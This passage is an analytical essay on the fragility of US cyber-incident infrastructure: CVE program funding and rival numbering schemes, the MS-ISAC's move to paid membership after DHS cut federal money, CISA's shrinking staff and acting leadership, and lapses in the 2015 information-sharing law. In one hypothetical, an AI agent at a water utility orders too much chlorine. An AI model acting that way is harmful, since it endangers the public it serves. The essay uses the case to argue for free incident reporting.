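The extension postponed the problem to March 2026. On January 21 of that year, the board learned that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), a report by Cynthia Brumfield published on March 9, explained that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to sources, the program had apparently moved from a discretionary item to a protected line in CISA's budget.

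Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, told CSO Online that the program used to compete with other projects for whatever money was left over, and called the new arrangement "a huge change". His approval is fairly persuasive because, as a founder of the main alternative, he had more reason than most to call the program's funding shaky. But a protected line in an agency's budget is less secure than a law, because a future director or Congress could presumably change it.

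The terms of the new contract are secret even from the board. One member asked to see it at several meetings, and MITRE declined, citing legal protections around the agreement. A request under the Freedom of Information Act went unanswered. "It's a mystery contract with a mystery number," a source close to the program told CSO Online. Without the text, the board can't check when the contract ends, whether it includes another option, or who would run the list if MITRE could not. There may be good reasons to keep prices confidential, but CISA could publish the end date without disclosing prices. That alone would prevent a repeat of April 2025, when the board got one day's notice.

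In September 2025, CISA announced that the CVE program was moving from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era", and a year later it published a framework for doing so. The framework divides quality into four parts: governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Its suggested measures include the speed of governance decisions, the number of active numbering authorities, system uptime and how often published records need correcting. Mascellino (2026) points out in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that the framework sets no targets or deadlines for any of these measures.

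Critics mostly support these aims but doubt they will be carried out. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that many of the proposed measures "can be measured today, but simply aren't shared publicly" (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Publishing them would also help with resilience, since falling uptime or slower decisions could warn users of trouble well before a contract runs out. Tom Alrich, who works on a standard for naming software products, objected that nothing in the framework would fix what he considers the program's biggest problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable product identifier.

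Judging by its recent minutes, the board is busy with routine maintenance. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August 19 record that members discussed a pilot for AI companies and agreed to clarify that when a numbering authority leaves the program, it returns its unused numbers and the program rejects them as unused. On September 2 they discussed records that describe several flaws under one identifier. According to the CVE Program, they planned to change "should" to "must" in the rules on giving each flaw its own number, and to develop penalties for numbering authorities that ignore the rules, with removal from the program as a last resort.

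The attendance lists suggest a smaller weakness, which is that CISA's role in the program may depend heavily on one person. CISA has three seats on the board, but only Lindsey Cerkovnik, its vulnerability response chief, attended either meeting. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that she is leaving for a job that starts in November. Two meetings are little evidence, and her colleagues may be active elsewhere. Still, she has been the program's main public advocate within CISA, and secure funding will not replace her knowledge of it.

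### What each alternative could replace

Four alternatives to the program have attracted attention since it nearly lost its funding. They would replace different parts of it, so even if one succeeded completely, the others could still be needed.

| Alternative | What it could replace | What it would still need | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Foundation | Governance and funding | Donors, and MITRE's cooperation | Was reconsidering its role in March 2026 |
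| European Vulnerability Database | Publication of records | CVE identifiers | In operation |
| ENISA as a root | Supervision of numbering authorities | MITRE's central systems | 20 numbering authorities in August 2026, of which 8 had moved from MITRE |
| Global CVE system | Numbering | Acceptance by vendors and toolmakers | Launched by April 2025 |

The CVE Foundation had the most ambitious goal. Its founders wrote that board members had "longstanding concerns" about the sustainability and neutrality of a global resource with one government sponsor. But on its first day, the foundation's website contained only a press release, and the founders had not said how they would fund the foundation. It would also have needed MITRE's help to take over smoothly, because MITRE owns the CVE trademark and runs the systems. After CISA secured the program's funding, the foundation began to reconsider its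 plans. "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" Allor asked. That is a sensible use of volunteers' time, but if the contract is at risk again, the foundation may have to start almost from the beginning.

The European Vulnerability Database has firmer backing. An EU law, the NIS2 Directive, provides for it, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, maintains it. If the CVE website went down, Europeans could still look up flaws in this public database. However, it is built around CVE identifiers. It could keep displaying old records and add new information from European response teams, but it would not by itself give each flaw a new number shared worldwide.

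ENISA's work inside the CVE program may prove more important than its database. According to ENISA's *Stepping up our role in Vulnerability Management*, the agency became a root in November 2025 and began to recruit and supervise European numbering authorities. By August 2026 it supervised 20 of them, including 12 it had recruited and eight it had taken over from MITRE. That is under 4% of the program's total. Europe had 83 numbering authorities in April, so most of them probably still report to another root.

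The moves are voluntary. DIVD, a Dutch group that reports security flaws, explained its move in *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA*. It said it had a good relationship with MITRE, but US budget cuts and shifting priorities had convinced it that coordinating the disclosure of flaws was too important to rely on one organization in one country.

These organizations now have a supervisor that does not depend on CISA's contract, but they still publish through the same central systems as everyone else. ENISA wants to become the third top-level root, which would give it a seat on the board. No foreign government has one today. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026) reports that ENISA hopes to reach that level by early 2027. Nobody has joined MITRE and CISA there before, so there is no established procedure, and ENISA officials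 describe their own team as very small.

Only the Global CVE system, or GCVE, could keep issuing new numbers if the CVE program stopped altogether. Luxembourg's national computer incident response center launched it as a decentralized alternative. Each participating organization gets its own number and includes it in every identifier it issues, so two organizations can't accidentally create the same identifier, and neither has to request a block of them from a central office. But an identifier is only useful if other people recognize it. Vendors have little reason to print GCVE numbers in their advisories until their customers' tools can read them, and toolmakers have little reason to support the numbers until vendors use them.

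Some companies took a simpler precaution. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep assigning them if the central system faltered. This costs almost nothing and keeps the familiar format, but it is only a stopgap, because the blocks run out and somebody still has to publish the records.

### One flaw with two identifiers

Building alternatives risks giving one flaw several names. Suppose a researcher in Luxembourg finds a flaw in the login page of a controller for water pumps, and a GCVE participant publishes it under a GCVE number. A month later, the manufacturer discovers the same flaw, fixes it and assigns a CVE number. Neither party knows about the other's record.

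A utility that follows only the CVE list hears about the flaw a month late. A second utility follows both lists, so its software lists the flaw twice. After its staff install the manufacturer's update and close the CVE entry, somebody has to work out why the other entry is still open. When attackers later start to use the flaw, a European response team issues a warning that cites only the GCVE number. An engineer at the first utility searches for that number in a system that contains only CVE records, finds nothing, and may conclude that the warning is about another product.

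Matching two numbers for the same flaw is easy, but the work adds up because every organization has to do it separately. Imagine that 10% of 100,000 new flaws in a year had a second number and that an analyst needed 15 minutes to match each pair. Every company that tried to keep a complete list would have 10,000 pairs to match, which would take 2,500 hours, more than a full-time job. The day after the scare, Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Lyons of The Register that competing standards would defeat the program's purpose of giving each flaw a single reference that everyone can use.

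Cross-references remove most of this work. If the GCVE and CVE records list each other's numbers, the utility's software can merge the two entries automatically, and one person has done the matching for everyone. Fewer tables are needed if all the systems link to the same one. Linking every pair of *n* systems takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, which is ten for five systems, but linking the other four to CVE takes only four. The European database already links to CVE. GCVE also has a standard way of writing existing CVE numbers in its own format, so it risks creating duplicates only when it numbers a new flaw.

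This has two limits. First, somebody must notice that two records describe the same flaw, which is hard if one of them does not say exactly which product and version it affects. Second, if CVE is the common reference and stops issuing numbers, new records in the other systems have nothing to link to. The operators of those systems would then have to agree on a new common reference during the crisis, unless they had chosen one in advance.

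A single numbering system such as the CVE program reduces duplicates but does not eliminate them. Each numbering authority usually avoids them by keeping to an agreed scope, as Microsoft does by numbering flaws in its own products. In 2026 the program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary permission to number flaws that their models find in certain software. Two models searching the same open-source code could easily find the same bug in the same week, and the board has set up a small group to review scope, duplicates and who gets credit. The records that the board discussed in September have the opposite fault. If one number covers two flaws, a company may fix the first, mark the number as closed and remain exposed to the second.

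### Who should pay and who should decide

In September 2025, CISA argued that it should stay in charge because a government agency is accountable to the public for keeping the program going, whereas private organizations would have conflicts of interest and put shareholders ahead of national security. CISA official Chris Butera said in 2026 that the agency had supported the program for more than 25 years "without fail". CISA was created only in 2018, but the government's support is older. That record is still a strong argument for CISA, because no rival has shown that it can run a system on this scale for even a year.

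Private companies already number the flaws in their own products, which weakens the argument about conflicts of interest. The program manages that conflict with shared rules, supervision by roots and a public list that makes omissions visible. CISA's argument about money is stronger, because if a few large vendors paid for the program, its managers might hesitate to punish one of them for breaking the rules. The penalties that the board is now drafting would then be hard to enforce.

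Supporters of international or independent control point to a mismatch between who uses the list and who pays for it. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement from the industry coalition Cybersecurity Tech Accord, calls for more international cooperation because the program relies so heavily on US oversight and funding. A government can fail such a program by not paying, as nearly happened in 2025, or by steering it toward national interests. Having several funders would protect against a loss of funding if the others could cover for one that dropped out, but it would protect against national steering only if the funders also shared control.

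Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a single list with a single payer. The pump controller example supports having one list, but several governments could fund it together, or a single payer could let many organizations run parts of it. CISA seems open to some of this. It is considering more diverse funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*, though it opposes privatization. Shared funding is difficult in practice because the data is free, so each potential funder can hope that someone else will pay. It would need firm commitments, which take longer to negotiate than a contract between one agency and one nonprofit.

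Some members of Congress want to make the US role permanent. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in June, describes a proposal to add the CVE program to the annual defense bill after what the article calls a "contracting fiasco". Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who used to work at CISA, examined the text of the proposal, Amendment 812, for the security company runZero (2026). It would put CISA formally in charge of the program and limit the board to 15 members. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members but could remove them only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. Money for the program would remain available until spent, and CISA could accept voluntary contributions from abroad.

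The funding clause would be useful, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the scare of 2025, which happened in April, months before the end of the federal budget year. CISA attributes the scare to a contract review. A rule requiring CISA to decide on an option 90 days before a contract ends would address that failure more directly. CISA officials have cautioned that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt, but this deadline wouldn't affect its technical decisions.

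Beardsley likes parts of the amendment, including the possibility of a board with real authority over the operator. He worries that if the US government openly controlled the system, other countries would be encouraged to build their own and split up the numbering again. But he acknowledges that other countries work comfortably with NASA and the US weather and oceans agency, which are plainly part of the US government. Congress has not settled the question. On June 30, the House voted down the rule for debating the defense bill, so it never reached the amendment, and the Senate's version did not mention CVE.

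Europe could split the numbering by law, whatever its engineers prefer. CSO Online's source said that discussions had begun about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE. The act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, so if it were amended, companies selling in Europe would have to use the new identifier even if their customers didn't want it. For now, officials on both sides say they want one system, and an ENISA official said in August that he did not expect another model to emerge. Lisa Olson of Microsoft, who also sits on the board, was less sure, saying that the program would have to "rise to the moment" to keep a competitor from replacing it. Katie Noble of Intel, another board member, doubted that the program could keep up with the large number of flaws discovered by AI.

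## What happened when the information-sharing center for US states and localities lost federal money

In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, decided to stop funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns state and local governments about cyberattacks. By contrast, when the NVD lost its contractor and the CVE program nearly lost its contract, the agencies in charge still wanted the work done. The MS-ISAC is still running without federal funding, but by June 2026 it had lost about 70% of its members.

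### What the MS-ISAC did for its members

The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), which is separate from CISA, runs the MS-ISAC. For about 20 years, federal money let the MS-ISAC offer free membership to state agencies, counties, school districts, public hospitals, water utilities and other public bodies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories, on the day the last of that money ended.

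A county under attack could call the MS-ISAC's security operations center for help at any hour. Members could also install Albert sensors, which monitor network traffic for signs of intrusion, and use a filter that blocks connections to harmful websites. Analysts combined data from these tools with members' reports and outside sources, then sent warnings. Carlos Kizzee, who leads strategy for the MS-ISAC, told county officials in October 2026 that when one member encounters something that looks new, staff want to "capture that in an alert and push it out across our membership" (National Association of Counties, *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut*, 2026).

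The MS-ISAC also helped with incidents that weren't attacks. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in July 2024, the MS-ISAC gave counties up-to-the-minute information about the effects. The water agent's failure would be similar, because a supplier makes a change centrally and many small customers find out when their equipment misbehaves.

### How DHS withdrew the money

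The funding ended in stages over eight months, as Cybersecurity Dive and CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* (2025) recount.

| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | DHS withdrew about $1 million, which effectively closed the MS-ISAC's election center |
| March 6 | DHS canceled funding for ten categories of work, including threat analysis, incident response and outreach to members |
| June 23 | CIS introduced paid membership |
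| August | DHS barred states and localities from spending its cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership |
| September 30 | The agreement ended, and with it federal money for the remaining services, such as advisories and some of the sensors |

The election center was the Elections Infrastructure ISAC, a subgroup for state and local election offices. After the cut, its members had to buy MS-ISAC membership to keep their benefits. CIS reaffirmed its commitment to election offices in *Beyond Federal Funding* (December 2025), but those offices now have to compete for attention with every other kind of member.

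Reports differ on how much money was at stake, mostly because they measure different things. Congress appropriated $27 million for the MS-ISAC in 2025, according to StateScoop's *Sen. Mark Warner to introduce bill to restore MS-ISAC funding* (2026). The commonly quoted $10 million is the March cut alone, though some news reports treat it as all of the federal support. StateScoop puts that cut at about $8.3 million, or 53% of the $15.7 million that remained for the year, which may be why NACo describes the loss as about half the budget. Cybersecurity Dive's figure of $48.5 million a year doesn't fit the others, and may include other work or more than one year's money. The best reading is that the MS-ISAC had been getting about $27 million a year, lost $8 million to $10 million in March and has received no direct federal support since September.

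Congress had already appropriated this money, so an appropriation did not protect the MS-ISAC from a department that no longer wanted to spend it.

CIS covered part of the gap itself, at about $1 million a month. That replaced most of the first cut, which was $8.3 million, or about $1.2 million a month over the seven months from March to September. At $12 million a year, it would have covered less than half of the full $27 million agreement. CIS also sells security products and services, and that income probably allowed it to cover the gap. A clearinghouse funded entirely by one federal agreement would have had to shrink or close at once.

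### CISA's case that the work was redundant

DHS said the work it canceled in March was redundant and no longer served the department's priorities. CIS president Gilligan blamed a rushed spending review that relied on AI, and said CISA's leaders never answered his rebuttal. When the whole agreement ended, CISA (2025) described the change as a "new model" in which it would support states and localities directly, with grants, free vulnerability scanning, phishing assessments, regional advisers and help coordinating incident response. A CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had "nothing new" to offer in the near future to make up for the free services.

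CISA and the MS-ISAC did overlap, since both helped localities assess their defenses and respond to attacks, and both sent out warnings. But many of CISA's warnings depended on the MS-ISAC. Robert Beach, a city technology official in Florida who sits on the MS-ISAC's executive committee, said that it supplied more than 90% of the state and local threat intelligence that CISA distributed. Beach has a reason to give a high number, but in its announcement, CISA told governments with Albert sensors to keep dealing with CIS, so it was not proposing to replace one of the main sources of that intelligence. Cutting one of two organizations that send out the same warnings saves money only if the other can still get the information behind them.

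The grants were a weak substitute. Governments could not use them to pay for MS-ISAC membership. This disappointed North Dakota's security chief, who told StateScoop he had hoped to buy a statewide membership with grant money. The grant program was also in its final year. State technology officials were still asking Congress to renew it in November 2026, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

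Gilligan argued that localities would not spend their own limited money on the MS-ISAC if it duplicated something they could get for free. That is good evidence about the places that joined, but the departures are harder to interpret because some places could not pay and others did not think the service was worth the price. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, which cut off access for nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left after reviewing its own cybersecurity programs and deciding that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". Kentucky's decision gives CISA's argument some support, at least for a state with its own programs, but it is weaker evidence about a small Kentucky county that has no security staff and would now have to pay for membership itself.

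### From free membership to fees

The cheapest membership, for organizations with annual budgets under $25 million, rose by $500, to $1,495 a year, when the federal agreement ended. The four higher tiers rose by between $1,500 and $12,495. A state can also buy a statewide membership that covers all its localities, or a cheaper one for state agencies only.

As of mid-June 2026 the MS-ISAC had 5,618 members, 30% of the number it had when the funding ended, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). These were 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 localities that joined on their own, and 2,895 that joined through 15 statewide purchases. Gilligan called keeping almost half of the states a "huge success", given how little notice they had. CIS introduced the fees on June 23, 2025, and many states' budget years start on July 1, so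 a state that wanted to join often had to find the money in a budget it had already passed.

The July 2026 budgets were therefore the first for which states had a full year to plan. Eleven states had committed to statewide memberships by early February, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive counted 15 in June, and NACo reported 16 in November. The number of individual members may have grown faster, but few additional states rejoined once they had time to budget for it.

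Even where a state pays, most localities have not signed up. CIS's *Standing Strong Together* says that statewide purchases make more than 25,000 local bodies eligible. If roughly that many were eligible in June, only about one in nine had joined. Localities have to know about the offer and enroll, but the March cut had hit the staff who recruited members and helped them get started. CIS has since replaced the staff-led welcome session with a self-guided tour of its website. This saves money but doesn't recruit localities that have never heard of the MS-ISAC.

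Small and poor places are the most likely to drop out and have the fewest alternatives. For a town with a $1 million budget, the $1,495 fee is about 0.15% of annual spending. The town may be able to afford it, but someone has to request the money, which is also needed for services like water and trash collection. CIS offers discounts and free memberships to places that can show hardship. Of the 1,592 members it had in the lowest tier in June 2026, 254 (16%) received a subsidy. It is unclear how many others needed help and left without asking. A first-year waiver only postpones the problem for a town that still can't pay in the second year. John Matelski of the National Association of Counties cautioned that larger counties struggle with the fees too, because they have more money but also more demands on it.

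The June membership count includes organizations that had not yet had to decide whether to pay again. Organizations that signed up on their own before September 1, 2025, got 18 months for the price of 12, so their first renewals fall between late December 2026 and the end of February 2027. Many of the roughly 2,000 local governments that had joined by that October may have used this offer.

### The organization, its intelligence and its coverage

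The MS-ISAC survived as an organization. It has fewer staff and still relies on some subsidy from CIS, but it kept its operations center open and continued to publish warnings. In September 2026 CIS was healthy enough to start a cyber defense pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). Gilligan expected finances to become more stable by the end of 2026, though he would not say how long the subsidies would last.

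CIS also maintains that the quality of its intelligence held up. CIS's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* calls the effect of the new model "minimal overall and in some aspects actually positive". Its best evidence is that the federal government had funded only about 200 of the more than 1,100 Albert sensors, with members buying the rest, and that CIS had added nearly 300,000 sensors on individual computers and servers since 2021. Federal sources had supplied over 35% of incoming data, but less than 2% of that data was both unique and shareable. In June 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported nearly 1,100 network sensors and about 400,000 protected devices, with only slight dips as members left.

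Given these numbers, it is plausible that the MS-ISAC lost little raw data. But CIS sells the memberships, and customers would have less reason to buy them if it admitted that quality had fallen. The number of sensors is also weak evidence of whether analysts turn the data into accurate and timely warnings. CIS concedes that staff cuts hurt this work at first, but says that automation and fewer requests from federal agencies have since made up for the cuts. It also reports that Albert detections rose 18% in 2025 and credits better detection rules, but more attacks would also raise the count. A more convincing test would compare how quickly members received warnings before and after the cuts.

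Some of the sensor data may also disappear later. CIS promised members with federally funded device protection that they could keep it at no extra cost through September 30, 2026, but guaranteed nothing after that. Members with paid sensors could keep them until their contracts ran out, but would have to be MS-ISAC members to renew.

Coverage fell the most, though the 70% drop probably overstates the loss of protection. Membership had been free, so the old total included places that rarely used it. When CIS began removing members that had not paid, it started with those that used few services. Only about 7,500 subscribers had signed up for its real-time threat feeds, well under half the old membership. But Government Technology reported that 78% of the counties that answered a survey by their national association used MS-ISAC services in some way, so most of the lost members may not have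 been inactive.

Places that left haven't lost access to all of the center's information. CIS said it would post operations center advisories on its website, typically within 72 hours of emailing them to members, and release edited threat reports about two weeks after members get them. Kizzee also announced a free program, MS-ISAC Connect, that would let any organization attend events, talk to peers and see the data the MS-ISAC produces, according to Route Fifty's *'It's not over': Cyber info-sharing center begins 'next chapters'* (2026). He was less sure what help a nonmember would get during an attack, and said the details were still being worked out. A 72-hour delay matters little in a slow campaign, but it could make a warning useless if attackers move from town to town within a day.

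### What the remaining members lose

The members who stay also depend on those who leave, because each member can be the first to report a new attack. Suppose a criminal group starts attacking towns one at a time through a flaw in their payroll software, and every victim that belongs to the MS-ISAC reports it immediately. If 60% of towns are members and the group picks its targets at random, the chance that at least one of the first five victims is a member is 99%:

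*1 − (1 − 0.6)⁵ = 0.99*

If membership falls by 70%, to 18% of towns, the chance drops to 63%. The first report then comes after an average of 5.6 attacks, up from 1.7. Each extra attack before that report hits another town that a warning could have helped, and some of those towns may be paying members.

The effect is likely to be uneven. Before the funding ended, the MS-ISAC had about one Albert sensor for every 17 members, so most places that left probably had none. Their departure barely reduces the sensor count, but it removes people who might have called in to report a problem. A small town that uses the same payroll software as a thousand other small towns has lost more than a state government worried about attacks on large networks, which might notice no change. This could explain how CIS can truthfully report nearly as much sensor data as before while the MS-ISAC learns less about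 attacks on small places. Gilligan acknowledged in October 2025 that quality might fall slightly.

An AI clearinghouse that charged fees, such as the proposed ISAC for AI, could develop the same blind spot. Large AI developers could easily pay, but the clearinghouse also needs reports from people like the night operator at the water utility, who sees the agent order too much chlorine. If the utility has dropped out to save money, the clearinghouse may not learn of the problem until a hospital reports it. This is a reason to keep reporting free even if members have to pay for other services, because charging for it discourages people from supplying information that everyone else needs.

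### Attempts to restore the funding

DHS loosened its grant restrictions in 2026. On June 16, its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) clarified that states and localities could use cybersecurity grants to buy individual services from the MS-ISAC. According to StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can't be used on 'bundled' services*, they still could not buy a membership that combined several services, because FEMA couldn't tell how much of the price went to each one. A town with no security staff needs the bundle more than any single product, though FEMA's concern is reasonable for an auditor. CIS has since announced, in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that governments can use the grants for membership too. Unless Congress renews the grant program, this will help only governments that still have grant money.

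Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a more lasting solution, the *Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The bill would give the MS-ISAC $50 million a year, nearly twice what Congress provided for 2025, and would appropriate the money for every future year without a new vote each time. In return, the operator would have to offer free membership and core services to every state, local, tribal or territorial body that applied. The bill would also require CISA's director to sign an agreement with the operator, a response to DHS's withdrawal in 2025 of money that Congress had provided.

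Warner introduced the bill on June 8, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its homeland security committee. In November the MS-ISAC still had no federal funding, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Even if a later version passes, former members may be slow to return. The bill would give CISA and the MS-ISAC 60 days to plan how to contact them, but former members would still have to sign up, and thousands that could already join at their state's expense have not.

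## The shrinking of CISA and the lapses in its legal tools

When federal money for the MS-ISAC ended in September 2025, CISA promised to support states and localities directly. By then it had lost almost a third of its staff. CISA has had no confirmed director since January 2025, DHS has closed two bodies through which outsiders worked with the government, and Congress has twice let the law that protects information sharing lapse. Different people made these decisions for different reasons, and the decisions weakened different parts of incident response.

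### Staff and money

CISA had about 3,400 employees before President Trump's second term and about 2,200 in June 2026, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026). That is a loss of 35%, and most of it came early. A letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) and four other House Democrats to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites reports that nearly 1,000 people had left by mid-2025. They left through buyouts, early retirement and layoffs, according to Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025).

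Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, offered another explanation in May 2026, saying that CISA had lost more than 1,000 employees because of a 76-day DHS shutdown that had just ended (Washington Examiner's *Mullin warns of challenges with DHS restart after thousands quit during shutdown* (2026)). But most of those employees had left more than half a year before the shutdown began in February 2026. The shutdown could explain some of the 200 or so later departures.

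The budget is harder to pin down because the figures that people quote most often are proposals.

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $3.01 billion | CISA's annual budget when the debate over 2026 began |
| $495 million | Cut that the White House first proposed for 2026 |
| $135 million | Cut that House appropriators proposed for 2026 |
| Up to $707 million | Cut that the White House proposed for 2027 |
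| Nearly $144 million | Surplus that the administration moved to immigration enforcement in 2025, according to one senator |

Matishak and Smalley (2026), in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*, write that the administration has "slashed" the budget "by billions". That can't be right, because CISA had about $3 billion a year and the two White House proposals together come to only $1.2 billion. The staff losses are real, though, and most of them came before Congress had passed any of these cuts. Congress has also added money in places, including funds for CISA's election security work in its 2026 DHS appropriation. In June, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Mullin to ask how he planned to spend those funds, which was a reasonable question after DHS's treatment of the MS-ISAC's appropriation.

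The administration now wants to rebuild part of what it cut. Acting director Nick Andersen announced a plan in March 2026 to hire more than 300 people, and in June Mullin told Congress that the ideal number of staff was 2,800, which would restore half of the loss. White House budget director Russell Vought was also open to rehiring, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026). But the headcount was lower in June than in December, so the March plan had not yet produced net growth.

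The administration's 2027 budget request also conflicts with the hiring plan. It would remove as many as 766 full-time employees, which Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* describes as a quarter of the staff. A quarter of the current 2,200 employees is only 550, so the request probably counts from about 3,060 funded posts, many of them empty. Removing 766 would leave about 2,300 posts, roughly enough for the current staff but 500 short of Mullin's target. Walkinshaw's letter puts the proposed cut higher, at nearly 900 posts.

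### Nearly two years of acting directors

Jen Easterly, CISA's last Senate-confirmed director, left in January 2025. Acting directors have led the agency ever since: Bridget Bean until May 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala until February 2026, and now Andersen. Trump nominated Sean Plankey for the permanent job in March 2025, but senators stalled the nomination while they pressed other demands, and Plankey withdrew in April 2026.

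Federal law limits most acting officials to 210 days, so Andersen's term ran out on September 24. Matishak and Smalley report that he stayed on through "a bureaucratic move". On November 9 Trump reset the time limit by nominating Michael LoSapio, security chief at the data analytics company Palantir. Geller (2026) reports in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* that LoSapio gave few details at his hearing ten days later about how he would rebuild the agency. He also denied that the Capitol was attacked on January 6, 2021. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that a Democrat and a Republican then planned to place holds, which are objections that slow a nomination. If the Senate adjourns without a vote, Trump will have to nominate him again in January, when Democrats take control.

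Hiring is the clearest example of a delayed decision. "Put him in place, let him hire his people," Mullin said in June of the expected nominee (The Record's *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee* (2026)). He expected rebuilding to take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a director, according to HSToday's *DHS Plans to Rebuild CISA Workforce After Director Confirmation*. On that schedule, a confirmation in early 2027 would bring CISA to 2,800 people in early 2028, about three years after the cuts began. An acting director can also hire, as Andersen's March plan shows, so the delay was at least partly a choice. CISA also had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, by the spring of 2026.

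In other respects CISA has worked reasonably well under Andersen. John Zangardi, a former DHS technology chief, said that morale had recovered from a "pretty stark" state a year earlier, and leaders of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee praised him. Andersen also published a long-term strategy in October. Unlike the labor and employment boards that lost their quorum in 2025, an agency with a single head can keep issuing advisories under an acting one. The vacancy probably does more harm to CISA's influence outside the agency. *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said a confirmed director helps CISA compete for its priorities at the White House. He doubted that anyone there wanted to raise CISA with the president at all.

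### The review board and the partnership council

On January 20, 2025, DHS dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including those of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board, made up of federal officials and outside experts, investigated major cyber incidents and published what it learned, somewhat as the National Transportation Safety Board does for crashes. In 2024 it examined how Chinese hackers got into US officials' Microsoft email accounts and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies, when DHS dismissed its members.

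DHS said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and focus its committees on national security. It did not need Congress's approval, because the board rested on a 2021 executive order and its members served at the department's discretion. Few others can do the board's work. Each phone company can investigate its own network, but it has little reason to publish its mistakes and can't see what happened at its competitors. An AI review board that rested on an executive order could lose its members just as easily in the middle of an investigation.

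In March 2025 DHS also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Groups that advise federal agencies normally have to hold open meetings and release their records, but the council was exempt, so a dozen water utilities could discuss their weaknesses with CISA without revealing them to attackers. Any one utility can still call CISA, but its lawyers may object to a group meeting that could become public. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share threat data, told Axios in 2025 that some infrastructure operators had heard nothing from CISA for months.

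The states also noticed the council's absence. At a House hearing in May 2026, Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, said CISA should bring the council back. At the same hearing, Tennessee's chief information officer, Darby (2026), asked for more of CISA's free services and immediate warnings about new threats.

### What the 2015 information-sharing law protects

Suppose a bank discovers an internet address that attackers are using and wants to tell CISA and three rival banks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the bank from lawsuits over sharing the address, provided it follows the act's rules, and exempts the exchange from antitrust law. The bank's report to CISA is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the act restricts how regulators can use it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that losing these protections could discourage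 companies from sharing information with each other and with the government.

Congress set the law to expire after ten years. Since that term ended, Congress has renewed it only for short periods, in government funding bills.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks |
| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | In force under a first extension |
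| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed for three days |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a third extension |

The lapse dates come from CISA's guidance, as cited in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). Congress passed the third extension before the second ran out, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

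The February renewal applies retroactively to September 30, 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). If the bank shared its address in October 2025, it is now protected. But its lawyers had to decide whether to allow the sharing without knowing this would happen. Retroactive protection also does nothing about the warnings that other companies withheld during the lapse.

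Tying the law to the federal budget also created a common-cause failure. The 2015 law, the cybersecurity grant program for states and localities, and the last of the MS-ISAC's federal funding all ended with the budget year on September 30, 2025. A government shutdown began the next day, and DHS planned to keep only about a third of CISA's staff at work during it. A locality that had planned to rely on CISA if the MS-ISAC became unaffordable would have lost much of both on the same day. Congress could avoid this at no cost by giving each law and program a different expiry date, well away from the end of the budget year.

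### Whether companies stopped sharing

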